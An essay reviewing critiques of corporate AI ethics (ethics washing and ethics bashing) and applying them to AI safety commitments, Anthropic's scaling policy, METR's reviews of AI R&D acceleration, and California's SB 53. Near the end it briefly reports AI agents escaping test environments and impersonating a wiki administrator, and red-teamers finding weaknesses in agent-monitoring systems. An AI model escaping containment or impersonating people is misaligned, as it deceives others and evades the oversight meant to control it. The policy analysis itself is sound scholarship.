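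Van Maanen's main example is a 2019 paper by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls. They complained that there were too many lists of AI principles, then made another by combining what six existing lists had in common and adding one principle they thought was missing. Van Maanen also mentions a controlled study, reported by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved.

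He takes a different model from the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1970s served on a US commission on medical and behavioural research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do in a specific case. They began to disagree when they discussed principles. Jonsen and Toulmin therefore wanted to revive casuistry, a method of judging a new case by comparing it with similar ones. It had fallen out of favour in the seventeenth century, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked its practitioners for being too lax.

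Van Maanen wants something more political than casuistry, and he takes it from the Cambridge philosopher Raymond Geuss. Geuss would have people start with questions about a situation:

- Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and how does that affect the action one is considering?

Van Maanen adds the question of whom to act with. He applies the approach to the environmental damage from Amazon's Echo speakers. He writes that it is fairly easy to argue that Amazon should stop, but that if it did, Google or another company would take its place. Critics therefore have to decide whether they want to reform a company or change the economy around it, and whether to work from inside or outside.

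The focus on principles is a doubtful explanation for ethics washing. Facebook's Oversight Board decides one case at a time, but this hasn't extended its remit to the News Feed. Pascal accused the casuists of bending moral rules to suit worldly demands, much as critics now accuse corporate ethicists. And the commission on which Jonsen and Toulmin served published three general principles in its Belmont Report, which helped to shape binding US rules for research on human subjects. Principles seem to work well enough when law backs them. Van Maanen acknowledges that funding and lobbying may also matter and that he hasn't studied them extensively. Funding and lobbying look like the better explanation, because a company that pays for non-binding advice can ignore it whether it comes as principles or as cases.

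Much of van Maanen's criticism also doesn't apply to Bietti, who writes in 2021 that high-level principles for AI are arguably too abstract to guide anyone. She recommends Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy, which examines what a norm requires in a particular context. Bietti also describes John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", in which people keep revising their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. This is closer to what van Maanen wants than to what Floridi and Cowls did.

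She could also reply that he makes the moral question look too easy. Most people know without philosophy that damaging the environment is bad, but people who agree on all the facts about surveillance may still disagree about whether to limit it or ban it. Asking who benefits will identify the winners, but somebody still has to use moral philosophy to argue that the result is unfair.

Van Maanen's own question, whom to act with, is harder for Bietti to answer. Van Maanen follows Geuss's reading of Theodor Adorno and doubts that individuals, whether philosophers or corporate ethics officers, can do much about problems rooted in the economy. Bietti mentions employee movements and whistleblowers as signs of change, but she closes by asking scholars, policymakers and philosophers to value moral philosophy and apply it to technology. She calls for a new governance framework without saying who would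 make the companies accept it.

### Frank and Klincewicz on expertise

The philosophers Frank and Klincewicz (2023) take the term "ethics bashing" from Bietti but use it for a somewhat different problem. The bashers Bietti describes are reacting to companies that misuse ethics. Frank and Klincewicz fear a backlash against what they call a "firehose of fears, misunderstandings, and competing narratives" about AI, which could make people cynical about the whole field. To counter this, they try to define what AI ethics covers and who is qualified to do it.

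Frank and Klincewicz illustrate the limits of the field with software that predicts who will commit another crime. They argue that a magic eight ball used for the same purpose would be just as objectionable, so the problem may be predictive policing itself and have little to do with AI. This is sensible philosophy, but as a job description for an ethicist in a technology company it would be convenient for the employer, because it would suggest that whether the police should use the product at all is a question for some other field. Bietti warns about this restriction. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, Frank and Klincewicz say that AI ethics should ask whether a problem needs a technological solution in the first place, which would make the question part of the field again.

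They are stricter about qualifications, and write that AI ethics work is best done by people with doctoral-level training in moral philosophy who publish in respected venues and belong to the profession. They think clear standards would make it harder for companies to give a public relations expert the title of ethicist, or for governments to go ethics shopping. Their example of ethics shopping is the British government, which dismissed its data ethics advisory board in 2023 and said it preferred to pick advisers from a pool of outsiders. They admit they don't know the details of the decision.

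Requiring credentials would keep public relations experts out of ethics roles, but a government could still choose the most agreeable philosophers. Training also doesn't give ethicists power over their employers, as Joshua Cohen's case at Apple suggests. Bietti attributes the problem to who pays ethicists and what they are allowed to question, and she thinks that lawyers, technologists and policymakers "do moral theorizing all the time".

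Frank and Klincewicz recognise that their standard has a drawback. More than 80% of people who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white, and the communities that predictive policing affects most would often have nobody who qualifies. Frank and Klincewicz still want those communities to be part of the conversation, but they don't explain how much weight to give the communities' views relative to the experts'.

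## What the critique implies for voluntary commitments and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Bietti's article does not discuss safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The AI company Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, two years after the article appeared. Applying her argument to these policies therefore extends it, and requires a reason to think that companies now use "safety" the way Google used "ethics" in 2019.

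### OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, come closest to giving one. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They counted 75 concepts year by year, used software to sort recurring phrases into themes, and checked by hand how OpenAI used the word "ethics".

OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics". Sixteen of the web articles (3.8%) contained any form of it. In 2024, the peak year for both terms, the site had seven mentions of ethics and 687 of safety. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new chief compliance officer, and used the word only because it was in his old job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word in the text. It was more common in research publications, where 31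 of 180 contained it, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

Wilfley and colleagues cite Bietti for the idea that ethics can become a reputational asset instead of a constraint, but they do not discuss ethics bashing. They report finding "significant ethics washing", which is an odd reading of their numbers, since a company can't easily use ethics language to protect its reputation if it avoids that language. They also write that OpenAI "increasingly omits" ethics vocabulary, but their table shows no mentions before 2019, so there was little earlier use to reduce.

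The word counts support a more modest claim, that OpenAI uses the language of safety to present itself as responsible. Whether that language is a cover depends on what the company does, which the study did not examine. Wilfley and colleagues recommend that later research compare companies' statements with their technical practice.

Other writers call the suspected practice safety washing, which means presenting work or policies as serious about AI safety when they do little to reduce risk. Adam Scholl used the term in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He started from greenwashing, so he seems to have reached the idea independently of Bietti. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the term more narrowly. They found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, which would let a company pass off a more capable model as a safer one. This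 measurement problem would exist even if no company had ever wanted to avoid a law.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks. By February 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, was listing frameworks from eight developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

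Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the first set of promises. They warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing, which is the charge of ethics washing. To test for this, they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

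The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The next weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so scores zero on weight security. That result is therefore poor evidence of broken promises, even though it is the most striking number in the study. The result on reporting flaws is better evidence, because a company that offers rewards for reports needs people to know about them and so has good reason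 to announce the scheme.

One indicator is directly relevant to Bietti's complaint that companies can overrule their ethicists. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company named a trust and safety team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed despite having the highest overall score.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because there is no way to know what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues think the first signatories probably scored high because their business practices already matched the commitments.

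### Anthropic's safety policy and METR's reviews

A score across 16 companies gives little information about how any one safety framework works. Anthropic's framework is a good one to examine closely because outsiders have reviewed how the company applies it. Neither Bietti nor Wagner wrote about it, so applying their arguments to it is an extrapolation.

Anthropic has often revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Both are built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for redaction and outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the February revision, concedes that earlier versions made it easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" by promising to stop development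 unilaterally under some conditions. The writer thinks this was never the right reading of the policy, but holds Anthropic responsible for the impression.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports must explain why the company decided to continue, but the company may declare in them that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that in April, version 3.2 also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, to request a review and approve the reviewer.

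One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

In the public edition of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private edition Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the doubt, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

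The public learned of the doubt because METR had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's wider investigation lasted 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team studied internal performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how the tests were analysed.

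Much of the evidence for this estimate is secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive if faster AI development is dangerous, but the redactions would also protect a commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered.

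Anthropic then changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two amended securities filings. In the first, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the second, dated 10 November, it said it had met it. It based the decision on what it expected from future models. METR's reviews may have hastened the change, but Anthropic had already said in the first filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

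Wagner asked for independent external oversight, which he said need not be public, so the redactions do not count against Anthropic here. It is harder to judge whether METR is independent. METR (2026) discloses that it did a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary. In another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR also has some stake in the success of such policies, having published a post in September 2023 on why it found them promising.

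METR's record suggests that it criticises Anthropic all the same. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. But METR can find and publish faults only on terms Anthropic agrees to, and nothing obliges Anthropic to act on them, so this is less than most people would mean by oversight.

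Anthropic does worse on Wagner's demand for transparent procedures that show why an organisation made its decisions. Its risk reports are supposed to provide this, but in the August report Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer about the acceleration threshold than it gave METR.

Bietti's argument that the company pays for ethical work and can overrule it fits METR only in part. Anthropic can't dismiss METR's staff as Google dismissed Gebru, and their work gave the public information that the company had left out. This benefit counts against the strong claim that ethical work commissioned by a company cannot primarily serve society. But Anthropic still makes the final decision. The founders and employees together can overrule even the Trust, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's securities filing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

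Bietti's question about scope is more damaging. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. METR measured how fast this was happening and how dangerous it was. Whether Anthropic should be doing it at all is a separate question, like whether the police should use facial recognition, and the policy gives outside reviewers no say in the answer. METR's employees can still raise the question elsewhere, which an ethicist on a company's payroll often cannot. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, wrote under her own name that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, four days before the company said so.

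Bietti also feared that corporate ethics, even when sincere, would create a "legitimacy buffer" and quiet the public. The response to METR's report was mostly the opposite. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full text. But he also praised the company for allowing the investigation, and wrote of the redactions that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it". His acceptance of secrecy in return for access is a small example of what Bietti feared. Both writers were already worried about AI, so their reactions don't show how the wider public responded.

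### Laws built on company frameworks

Companies can adopt voluntary measures before legislators know what to require. Wang and colleagues, though critical, grant that such measures let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. Anthropic's risk reports are an example. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but after reading the 186-page August edition he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

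Legislators have since built on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to meet binding duties under the AI Act, and its safety chapter calls for a written framework.

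This is hard to reconcile with the claim that voluntary promises prevent legislation. The companies had also told the White House that they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Hidvegi and Leufer hoped that the principles in the EU guidelines would make later law more straightforward, and SB 53 fits that hope fairly well.

It is easier to argue that the industry set the terms. SB 53 requires a company to keep its promises but lets it choose most of them, including the level of risk at which it will act. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by outsiders. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 has no such requirement, so it is weaker than SB 1047 on outside oversight, where Wagner's criteria are most demanding. Viljoen's account of Amazon's lobbying would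 lead us to expect this result, although the veto alone doesn't prove that the companies caused it.

A law of this kind also creates a bad incentive that none of these sources discusses. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company is safest when it promises little. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped some of its older requirements in February. The person who led the revision had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before Newsom signed the law, and argued that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Still, Anthropic and every other developer the law covers will face this incentive when they next revise their frameworks.

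### Dismissing safety research

Bietti's warning about ethics bashing can be extended to AI safety, though this is again an inference. The equivalent mistake would be to conclude that AI safety research is worthless, or that the dangers it studies are invented, because AI companies talk about safety for their own advantage.

Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, comes closest to documenting an equivalent of ethics bashing in AI safety. He calls AI companies "flawed messengers" about the dangers of AI because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing or of trying to capture their regulators, and he understands why the mainstream has "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, still thinks people should take the warnings seriously. He attributes the dismissal to the mainstream in general, much as Bietti described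 ethics bashing without quoting anyone who seriously held the view.

Critics who write under their own names tend to be more careful than anonymous ones. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objects to calling AI agents "rogue" when they escape their test environments, because the word treats software as a person and leads to misleading headlines. He still finds the incidents worrying, particularly one in which OpenAI's agents impersonated the administrator of a German wiki. He takes the evidence seriously while rejecting the vocabulary, as Bietti asked critics of corporate ethics to do.

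Wilfley and colleagues, a more borderline case, argue that "safety" favours technical staff and that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, shuts out affected communities and social scientists. This may well be true of how OpenAI divides its work. But if critics accept that safety is technical and separate from ethics, they let the company define "safety", just as people who said "we need justice, not ethics" let companies define "ethics". Every safety framework sets a threshold, and doing so is a moral decision about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

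Critics who dismissed the research would also lose some of their best evidence, because they need people who know how to test the company safety claims they suspect are hollow. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Both times they found previously unreported vulnerabilities.
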